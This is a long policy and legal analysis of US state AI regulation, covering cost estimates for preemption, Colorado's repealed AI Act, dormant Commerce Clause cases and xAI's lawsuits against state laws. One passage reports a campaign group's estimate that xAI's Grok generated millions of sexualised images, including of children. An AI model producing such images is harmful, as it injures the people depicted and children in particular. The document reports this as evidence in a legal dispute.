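In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws as a whole would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

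The first is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. Wagener starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research, and he assumes, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% improvement, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

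The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and Wagener's method for estimating it is flawed. He takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035. He labels the economy with that growth "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with an official forecast that he treats as the economy without preemption. He then counts about 17.3% of the difference as tax revenue. This credits preemption with all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI, which would be right only if state laws prevented all of that growth through 2035.

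Wagener doesn't seem to believe this himself, since the first half of his estimate assumes that preemption raises AI use by only 20%. On the same assumption, only a sixth of the gain in the second half depends on preemption, which is about $94 billion in tax revenue. That figure is still only as reliable as the 20% assumption.

CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months earlier, put the benefit lower, at up to $269 billion. It counted a flat $120 billion a year in extra output from AI, whereas the later version had the gain growing to $659 billion in 2035. The savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because Wagener lowered the productivity boost from 25% to 15%. The total more than doubled because he changed his forecast of AI's value. Neither version measures what any state law costs or subtracts anything for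 harm that the laws might prevent.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce based its estimates on Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) cite a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the act. The Chamber used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's rules nationwide. If the rules' only effect were to slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, the country might lose 92,000 jobs. If they also lowered productivity by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on the 1% figure, which nobody could check against experience because the act had not taken effect. Crenshaw and Richards do not estimate how much the act might have benefited people by preventing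 discrimination.

California's AB 1018 would have required companies and public bodies to assess automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Perault and Ramaswamy cite it to show how much state rules can burden AI developers, and quote an official estimate that it could cost "hundreds of millions of dollars annually". They correctly say that this is the cost to local government agencies, which would pay as users of such systems, so the estimate includes no figure for developers.

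*AB 1018* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, cites a Senate committee that calls the cost "unknown". Counties would have had to review their software for hiring, permits and property management, then pay for audits, staff and appeals. The most specific figure came from the University of California's health system, which expected to spend $42 million at first and $24 million a year afterwards. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition of covered systems was so vague it might include Excel workbooks, while the prisons department expected no immediate cost because it didn't think it used any such systems. A good part of the uncertainty therefore came from the bill's wording.

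The committee approved its analysis a week before senators narrowed the bill, partly by exempting generative AI, so the final version would probably have cost less. LAist reports that hospitals, large technology companies and the state's own judicial council opposed the bill, and it did not pass in 2025. Fiscal analyses are meant to alert legislators to public spending and do not count benefits. Supporters told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that the bill would prevent inaccurate and discriminatory decisions, but no estimate includes the value of that protection to people who would otherwise be wrongly refused a job.

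Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, asked four chatbots to read AB 1018 and estimate how many hours of work it would require of private companies. Most of their answers came to between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, though the highest was more than 13 times the lowest. Rinehart also projected that the cost to the whole economy could reach the low trillions even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. He says this total is certainly too high, because his method included many businesses that the bill would not cover. At his figures per firm, a total of $1 trillion would require between 167,000 and 500,000 companies to bear the full cost.

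In an earlier exercise, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* compared official and chatbot estimates of the work required by a California rule on risk assessments. The state estimated 120 hours in the first year, while two of the three chatbots gave estimates between 400 and 580. Chatbots are an odd source for such figures, but official estimates are also guesses. Only a survey of companies that had complied could show which was closer.

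One of Perault and Ramaswamy's figures does come from companies' accounts. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law took effect, while large companies' fell by less than 5%. The law is European and isn't about AI, so state AI laws may not have an effect of the same size. But as evidence that paperwork hurts small firms more than large ones, the study is better than any of the forecasts.

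### Why size thresholds matter

Compliance costs hurt small firms more because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. If a law costs every company it covers $2 million a year, a firm with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with $10 million spends 20%. That is more than many businesses earn in profit, so the smaller firm might have to close or leave the market.

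The $500 million revenue threshold in the frontier laws avoids most of this.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if every firm pays $2m | Share if only firms above $500m pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the threshold, no company pays more than 0.4%. A smaller frontier developer still has some lighter duties, so its true cost is a little above zero.

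The $2 million figure is hypothetical and may be too high. Rinehart asked chatbots to estimate the work required to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act, and the highest estimate was 2,810 hours in the first year. Even at $250 an hour, that comes to about $700,000, or 0.14% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the threshold. Illinois's audits will add to that total.

Engine worries that rules for the largest developers also affect the startups that build on their models. The rules could raise the prices those startups pay. If the billion-dollar developer passed its whole $2 million cost on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.2%, and a startup that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay $2,000 more. Delays to new models could hurt startups more, but none of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission to release one.

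Thresholds can also leave risks uncovered. CCIA complains that the frontier laws focus on large developers even though small ones can also build risky models. It may be right, but covering small developers would bring back the 20% problem, so the complaint is in tension with the argument that state rules crush small firms. AB 1018 had no such revenue threshold, and TechNet (2025) and its allies wrote that companies with 100 employees or fewer "must be exempted". Whether to exempt small companies is a harder choice for a law on hiring software than for a frontier law, because a company with 50 employees can discriminate as easily as one with 50,000.

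A frontier law also costs little compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. If a dozen developers each spent $2 million a year, the total would be $24 million. To justify that cost, the law would have to reduce the yearly chance of the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example by about 1 in 21,000. For a $1 billion disaster, the reduction would have to be 2.4 percentage points, which would be a large effect for a reporting rule. The cost argument against the frontier laws is therefore weak if they reduce the risk of the worst disasters even slightly, but if they don't reduce it at all, as Perault and Ramaswamy suspect, the money is wasted.

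### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, is the best example for people who think states regulate AI too heavily. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire, house or treat them. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess each system's effects in advance. Supporters called it the country's first comprehensive AI law.

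Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act from the start. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that legislators had been trying to revise it since he signed it. Polis called a special session in August 2025, but legislators couldn't agree on changes, so they postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the original act that summer. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

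Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, and mainly requires companies to tell people about the technology and their rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), as well as the impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

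Colorado's decision to repeal and replace its AI law is good evidence for the cost argument because the state was reversing its own policy. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law to mounting concern about overregulation and to the report of a bipartisan committee of legislators, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden of their own state's law. Other states had also rejected Colorado's approach. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas scaled back its version before passing it. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

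But the original act never took effect, so no company paid to comply with it in full, and its real cost is unknown. The lawsuit and pressure from the Trump administration also pushed Colorado to retreat, and it is hard to say how much legislators would have changed the act without them.

Colorado's experience is also weak evidence about frontier laws, because the act dealt with a different danger. It protected people from biased decisions, such as when a hiring program rejects older applicants. Whether it applied depended on how a system was used, not on the size of the system or the firm that ran it, so an employer with a small piece of software could have had to assess it. A company training the world's most powerful model had no duties under the act unless someone used the model for a decision of this kind, and the act would not have covered a model that helped a terrorist build a weapon.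 Legislators seem to have seen the difference, since Illinois passed its frontier law in the same year that Colorado retreated from its act.

### Whether a national risk needs a national rule

A dangerous AI model threatens people in every state, so Congress seems the natural body to regulate it. Frazier and Thierer add that data, computing and users are spread across the country. They object to the New York governor's boast of setting the "national standard", arguing that New York and California should not dictate one to companies in other states.

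Economists have a rule of thumb that the most local government that can do a job should do it, provided that it bears the full effects of its decisions (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Carnegie Endowment). A state that regulates frontier models doesn't bear the full effects, because developers spend huge sums to build one model and then sell it cheaply everywhere, so California's rules affect customers in Ohio.

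The benefits of a state's law also reach people in other states. If California's law prevented an attack on the national power grid, people in Ohio would be safer without having paid to enforce it. A state that counts only the benefits to its own residents may therefore regulate too little, or leave regulation to California, so safety advocates have as much reason as the industry to want a federal rule.

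Whether states should wait for a federal law is disputed. Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, wrote the joint letter *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* with Hester and other colleagues, most of them legislators in other states, during the 2025 fight over a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They accused Frazier and Thierer of "presenting a false choice", arguing that the real alternative to state laws was no lasting federal law. They said they would welcome a federal law "with teeth".

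Events have mostly supported that description of Congress. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. So even if a federal rule would be better than three state rules, that isn't a reason to have no rules.

Frazier and Thierer have a partial answer, because they do want Congress to act. They write that it could "easily federalize" the standards in New York's and California's frontier laws by giving the job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If they can accept the content of the rules, their remaining objections to the state versions are cost and principle. The cost of three nearly identical laws is low. The principle that one state shouldn't govern the others deserves more weight, but it would be easier to insist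 on if Congress had written a rule that state laws could interfere with.

Gonzalez and her co-authors are less convincing on cost. They call the burden "trivial for trillion dollar companies", which is true, but they were defending the states' power to pass every kind of AI law, including those that cover small firms. They also cited Colorado's act as an example of what a ban would destroy. One of them, the Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez, later sponsored the lighter law that replaced it. He may have been consistent, since a legislator can defend a state's right to make a law and still decide that the law was a poor one. Colorado corrected the act within two years without help from Congress, though a federal court and the Justice Department played a part.

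### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually overridden state laws on a new technology for one of three reasons: to prevent conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one state from setting policy for the whole country, or to use federal expertise. It has seldom overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

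Car emissions illustrate the first reason. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, after smog over Los Angeles got worse. The car industry opposed them and then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry asked for a national standard, and in 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California seek a waiver. Manufacturers found two standards workable. The frontier laws have followed a similar course so far. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, and described the states' convergence as a kind of "reverse federalism".

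In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring special labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill from Congress that replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this was reasonable because Vermont was out of line with other states, most experts thought its rule was mistaken, and there was a real chance that it would spread.

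In September 2025, Colorado's AI Act was the closest equivalent to Vermont's law, but it failed the third test because other states were not copying it, and it is now gone. Two more states have followed California's frontier law, so it is no longer an outlier, and many experts think its approach is sound. Tennessee's chatbot law looks more likely to play the role that Vermont's did. If other states copied it, Congress would have good grounds to step in, and Vermont's case suggests that Congress can act quickly when an industry is alarmed.

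The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is one famous precedent for people who want Congress to remove state laws without replacing them. It stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal control of the same things, because Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. Airfares fit the business-led case well because a passenger who finds a ticket too expensive can buy another.

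Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, shows that the airline act has little in common with the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The airline act left most state aviation laws in place, including those on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences, and Congress passed it after decades of experience with air travel. The AI ban would have covered almost any state law aimed at AI, and the House passed it only a few years after chatbots became popular.

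The act also left aircraft safety to a federal regulator. Congress had created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian planes, and when it passed the act twenty years later, it did not expect competition to replace safety inspectors. Following the airline model faithfully would mean leaving AI's prices and capabilities to the market and catastrophic risk to a federal agency, but no such agency has binding rules to enforce for frontier AI.

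Bullock argues more broadly that nobody can divide authority over a new technology in advance. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, but Congress took over regulation of the interstate wholesale trade only in 1935, once power could travel long distances. If Congress had banned all state rules on electricity at the start, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians. He accepts that waiting has risks too, because a bad early law can be hard to remove. In November 2025, he thought the fear of overregulation was still speculative, because no state AI law then in effect placed a significant burden on developers. This last point is less clear now if Engine is right about Tennessee's law.

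### Which government has the expertise

Even a well-intentioned state may lack the staff to supervise AI developers. When California estimated the cost of AB 1018, its Civil Rights Department asked for eight new positions and money for an outside consultant. The federal Food and Drug Administration, by comparison, employs thousands of scientists. A small state agency would struggle to judge whether a developer had properly tested its models for biological weapons risks. If three states each hired specialists to read reports from the same dozen companies, they would pay for the same work three times.

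Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, because the industry is national and the gravest risks concern national security. The federal government also has powers that no state has. It can compare a developer's claims with classified intelligence, and Brennen reports that the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on security grounds.

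But expertise is of limited use unless developers have a duty to cooperate. Bullock's own recommendations to Congress include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and proper funding, and requiring developers to report incidents. Past cases suggest that regulators acquire expert staff after they are given responsibility. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan raised safety concerns, and it expanded the Food and Drug Administration's powers step by step over the twentieth century. A shortage of experts in Sacramento is a reason to create a federal regulator, but that regulator can't protect anyone until Congress creates it.

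When Congress acts, Bullock wants it to displace only the state laws that its own rules replace. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers at frontier developers would override the matching parts of California's SB 53, but not state rules on self-driving cars. This approach would remove some of the least expensive state laws and keep many of the costlier ones, such as those on hiring and chatbots, which regulate matters that states have long handled. Companies worried mainly about the patchwork of state laws would get less relief than they hope for.

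States can also enforce rules that the federal government writes. When food companies faced many different state labelling bills in the late 1980s, Congress set strict national rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. Under the same arrangement for frontier AI, federal specialists would write one set of definitions and set one deadline for reporting incidents, and the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois could still sue developers that ignored them.

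## How courts weigh a state's safety claim

Opponents of a state AI law can challenge it in court as well as in Congress. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and since the early 1800s the Supreme Court has read this power as also limiting the states, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. A state that burdens interstate trade may have to show that its law brings real benefits to its residents, so whether the law improves safety can become a legal question. In several well-known cases, a state said its law prevented accidents, the other side brought evidence that it didn't, and the state lost.

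### Three limits on state power

In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion among appellate lawyers, Paul Mezzina divides the doctrine into three branches:

- A state may not discriminate against outsiders. New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' rubbish, and Hawaii could not give a tax break only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce.
- A state may not regulate what people do in other states, although courts disagree about how far this rule still goes.
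- A state may not burden interstate trade far more than it helps its own residents, even with a law that treats everyone alike.

Judges apply the rule against excessive burdens through Pike balancing, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" favours the state, so a judge who finds the burden and benefits roughly equal, or who cannot tell which is greater, should uphold the law.

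Mezzina calls the balancing "very difficult" because judges have no common unit for comparing a company's expenses with a resident's safety. He thinks in practice they look for red flags, such as a severe disruption of trade or a benefit that seems far-fetched. With AI laws, judges would also lack good figures for both the expenses and the safety benefits.

### Trains, mudguards and trucks

Long trains jolt as the slack between their cars runs in and out, and these jolts injured railway workers, so Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. When the state sued the Southern Pacific railroad for running longer trains, the company produced evidence of the law's other effects. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so crews had to break them up on the way into Arizona and put them back together on the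 way out. This cost the railroads about $1 million a year. The company also had to run about 30% more freight trains in the state, which led to more collisions at road crossings. The trial judge concluded that the limit had made railways more dangerous. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court found that any safety gain was slight and doubtful, and struck the law down.

*Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) concerned an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks. Straight mudflaps were legal in at least 45 states, and Arkansas required them, so a truck could not legally use the same mudguards in Illinois and Arkansas. Changing them could take hours of welding. Illinois argued that curved guards were better at stopping stones from hitting the cars behind. The trial court found that they worked no better than flaps, trapped heat around the brakes and sometimes fell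 off on the road. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, but said the cost of fitting new mudguards would not have been enough by itself to justify doing so.

In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks, calling the state's safety interest "illusory". Neighbouring states allowed these trucks, so a trucking company had to go around Iowa or move its cargo to smaller vehicles at the border. The ban cost the industry about $12.6 million a year. After a 14-day trial, the judge had found that the 65-foot trucks were as safe as the 55-foot ones Iowa permitted. The ban also put more trucks on the road, or sent them on longer routes, which would tend to cause more accidents. Two of the justices who voted against Iowa said it was trying to make its own roads safer by sending the danger to its neighbours.

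Courts have not always required so much evidence. In 1933 the Supreme Court let Ohio keep an interstate trucking company off a crowded route, although, according to Frazier, the state relied on a report about just 2.5 miles of road.

The three states that lost were regulating accidents common enough to produce statistics, which could be compared with those from states without the same rule. An AI company challenging a frontier law would have no such statistics. It could still learn from Arizona's defeat, because the Southern Pacific railroad won partly by showing that a rule against one danger had increased another. Perault and Ramaswamy make the same kind of claim when they warn that catastrophe assessments will take effort away from routine faults, but they present this as a possibility, while the Southern Pacific had accident figures to support its claim.

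### How the pork case narrowed these challenges

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the pigs were raised. The producers estimated that compliance would cost between $290 million and $348 million, and most of the cost fell on farms in other states. The Supreme Court still upheld the law by five votes to four. It ruled without a trial because it found that the facts the producers alleged, even if true, would not violate the Constitution.

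The decision greatly weakened the argument that a state may not affect business elsewhere. According to Mezzina, practical effects in other states are no longer enough to invalidate a law. California had regulated sales within its borders, even though Iowa farmers had to build new pens as a result. He thinks the outcome might have been different if California had made it illegal to raise pigs a certain way in Iowa when the pork was later sold in California.

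Three justices doubted that judges could weigh the suffering of pigs against the price of pork. Four, including two of those three, saw no substantial burden, because producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. The other five disagreed, but Mezzina explains that the four justices' reasoning may still bind lower courts under a rule for finding a divided court's holding.

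Perault and Ramaswamy take some comfort from the split. They count six justices who wanted to keep Pike balancing and write that the four dissenters would have struck down the pork law. The dissenters would have sent the case back to the lower courts, which is a weaker position. Still, the challengers lost by only one vote in a case about animal welfare, and a case with different facts could go the other way.

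How much a law costs evidently does not decide these cases. Iowa's law cost $12.6 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of California's pork law even after adjusting for inflation, yet Iowa lost. Iowa had physically disrupted the movement of goods and could not show any benefit, and both of those factors still matter after *Ross*.

### California's SB 53 under the Commerce Clause

Suppose a large developer based in Seattle sued to stop California enforcing SB 53, with its published frameworks, model reports and incident notices.

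Discrimination would be the weakest ground for challenging SB 53, because the law treats Californian developers like everyone else. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state, which also matters to judges. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor once explained that courts trust state safety rules partly because local businesses usually bear the burden and can complain to their own legislators. California's AI companies did complain, and they won changes to the bill before it passed. Perault and Ramaswamy warn that process-heavy rules can protect large local companies from outside challengers, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the large companies.

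The Seattle developer would do better to argue that California was regulating conduct outside its borders. SB 53 contains no clause limiting it to models developed or deployed in California. It also requires a developer to follow its own framework, including the parts about internal use, so California could fine the company for skipping a test in a Seattle laboratory. That looks more like regulating a pig farm in Iowa than a sale in Los Angeles. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, objects to laws that forbid a company to release a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state. He accepts that the paperwork may be light, but calls it "the camel's nose into the tent", meaning that larger demands could follow.

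California's best reply is that courts can read the law narrowly. Allon Kedem, who was also on the panel, notes that judges often interpret a broadly worded state law as covering only products sold or used in the state, to avoid this problem. Jay's objection also fits SB 53 poorly, because a developer may publish its report at release and needs nobody's approval. The developer would need evidence of conduct with no real connection to California. That would be hard for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which almost certainly has Californian customers.

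To show a burden, the developer would need accounts of what SB 53 cost it beyond its existing spending on voluntary frameworks and Europe's code of practice. Evidence of disruption, such as a delayed release or safety engineers who stopped fixing known faults to write reports, would help more than evidence of high costs. California would answer that no state has yet forbidden what SB 53 requires, the kind of conflict Arkansas created in the mudguard case. The $24 million a year for a dozen developers in the earlier example would also be less than a tenth of the pork producers' lowest figure.

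The developer could then dispute the law's benefits, much as the trucking company did in Iowa. It would point out that a company can comply with a cursory framework, and that the incident rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. It could also call its own safety staff to testify that they would have run the same tests without the law. California would need evidence that a developer ran a test or added a safeguard because of SB 53. The state has an advantage here because it receives confidential reports on internal risks that no outsider has seen.

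Pike balancing counts local benefits, but an AI catastrophe could hurt people everywhere. If California could claim only its 14% share of the harm avoided in a $500 billion disaster, SB 53 would have to cut the yearly chance of that disaster by about 1 in 2,900 to be worth $24 million. If the whole country's losses counted, 1 in 21,000 would be enough. Both reductions are small, but no witness could prove or disprove either one. The result would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof, which under Pike is mainly the challenger.

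SB 53 would probably survive a court challenge, but that would not make it a good law. After *Ross*, a challenger must first show a substantial burden on interstate trade, so a judge could uphold SB 53 because it costs little to comply with, without asking whether it works.

### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

Kevin Frazier accepts that *Ross* has made the dormant Commerce Clause an unreliable weapon. In his July 2026 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he proposes another, which he calls the obstruction doctrine. A state law would be unconstitutional if it did any of the following:

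1. closed off access to a national market;
2. broke up a subject that needs one national rule;
3. hindered an established federal initiative.

He finds all three ideas in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland, but Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the law's main purpose was to prevent competition rather than to make the roads safe. He added that judging the need for interstate service was a federal matter, and that the refusal defeated the purpose of federal spending on the highway.

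Frazier argues that New York's RAISE Act breaks the second rule. In his view, frontier AI needs uniform treatment because one model cannot meet several states' standards at once. The strictest state would govern the whole country, as Arizona threatened to do with trains. Congress's silence would not help New York, because it may mean that the Constitution reserves the subject for a single national authority.

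He anticipates the objection that *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case and so should lose force as that doctrine declines. He answers that in *Ross* the Court questioned only whether judges can balance moral preferences against economic burdens, not the principles of market access and uniformity. That reading of *Ross* is fair but limited. He also draws on other parts of the Constitution, such as the clause protecting citizens of one state from unfair treatment in another.

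Frazier's use of the transport cases is less convincing. In the Arizona and Iowa cases, the Court discussed national uniformity, but it also examined the safety evidence and found it weak. Under the obstruction doctrine, a court could strike down a state law without examining that evidence, even if the law prevented many deaths. Frazier acknowledges that if Congress had no power to act after a court struck down a state law, the result would be "no rule at all", and he believes the Constitution tolerates that.

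RAISE is also a poor example of the problem he describes. He writes that governing frontier AI involves deciding who can develop leading models, how, and when, but RAISE mainly requires documents and reports. Washington State, by contrast, barred Buck from operating at all.

The rule about federal initiatives would give judges wide discretion. Frazier says that decades of spending or deliberate decisions to leave something alone can show a federal commitment, even if Congress has not passed a statute. A judge would have to work out what Congress meant by doing nothing about AI. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws suggests that Congress did not mean to override them. The doctrine would also reach far beyond AI laws. Frazier suggests that counties should not be able to ban data centres if national security requires those centres to be on American soil.

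Frazier presents the paper as a starting point and concedes that each of the three rules rests on a handful of cases. For now, it offers an argument that lawyers could try, and courts would have to accept much of it before it could threaten a frontier AI law.

### The AI cases so far

xAI has brought the three leading challenges to state AI laws. It relies on free speech in all three and on the Commerce Clause in only one.

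| Case | State law | xAI's legal theories | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Free speech, taking of property, vagueness | Injunction denied in March; appeal pending |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Free speech, Commerce Clause, vagueness, equal protection | Enforcement paused in April; state replaced the act in May |
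| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools | Free speech | Injunction denied in September; appeals court suspended the law in October |

The Colorado case came closest to testing the ideas in *Ross*. xAI argued that the state was regulating development entirely outside its borders, and Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that the company is based in California and has no Colorado office. No judge ruled on this argument. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI agreed to wait for the state's attorney general to issue detailed rules before seeking an injunction, and he agreed not to enforce the act against the company until the court had ruled on its motion. The court's order of 27 April gave xAI 28 days after the final rules or a replacement law to file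 a new motion or complaint, if it needed one (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The pause is therefore little evidence of whether the original act was constitutional, and the act's repeal makes a ruling on that question less likely.

The US Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April. In January, following an executive order from President Trump, it had created an AI Litigation Task Force, and the attorney general's memo gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). The order listed the Commerce Clause among the grounds for such suits, but in Colorado the department argued only that the act violated equal protection. It said that liability for unintended disparities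 would force developers to discriminate by race and sex, and it objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity. Cooper and colleagues observe that the department did not mention effects on interstate trade in its complaint or the task force in its announcement.

The department's other known filing supported xAI in Minnesota, where state law bars companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image exposing an intimate body part that the original did not show. The department's statement, filed on 18 August, took no position on the injunction (The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*). It objected that Minnesota's definition went further than federal law and would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and it warned that excessive state rules could harm national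 and economic security (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The federal government has not yet used the dormant Commerce Clause in either case, and neither case concerns a frontier safety law. A separate Justice Department group coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026)).

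Minnesota had much stronger evidence of harm than any state has of catastrophic risk. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures. The courts have not yet weighed this evidence publicly. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an injunction on 4 September, mainly because it had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the public interest favoured the state, but did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

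On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The judges may have thought the law's definition too broad, but nobody outside the court can tell, so the order is not a finding that the law fails to protect people.

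### Free speech and the frontier laws

The California case matters most for frontier safety, although the law it challenges, AB 2013, is not a safety law in the same sense. AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they use to train their models. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. The free-speech argument could also be used against SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act, because they too require companies to publish information.

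The outcome depends on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes all three. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, courts often use a middle test from *Central Hudson*, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The test from *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' advertising, is the easiest for the state to meet. It allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

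These tests can be harder on a state than Pike balancing. Under Pike, the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive, whereas under the two stricter speech tests the state must justify its law. If California says it cannot measure a law's benefit, that may be good enough in a Commerce Clause case but a serious problem in a speech case.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models, and he applied the middle test. He thought it was too early to say whether the law required more than it needed to, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on free speech later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the court on 18 November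 to reverse Bernal, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

Supporters of the law want courts to apply the most lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* also argues for lenient review of laws that help the public get accurate product information. Benjamin Rashkovich, who worked on the nonprofit's brief, expects courts to lean towards California, but he told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions could suspend such laws unpredictably. A broad victory for xAI could endanger almost any disclosure law, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other disclosure laws.

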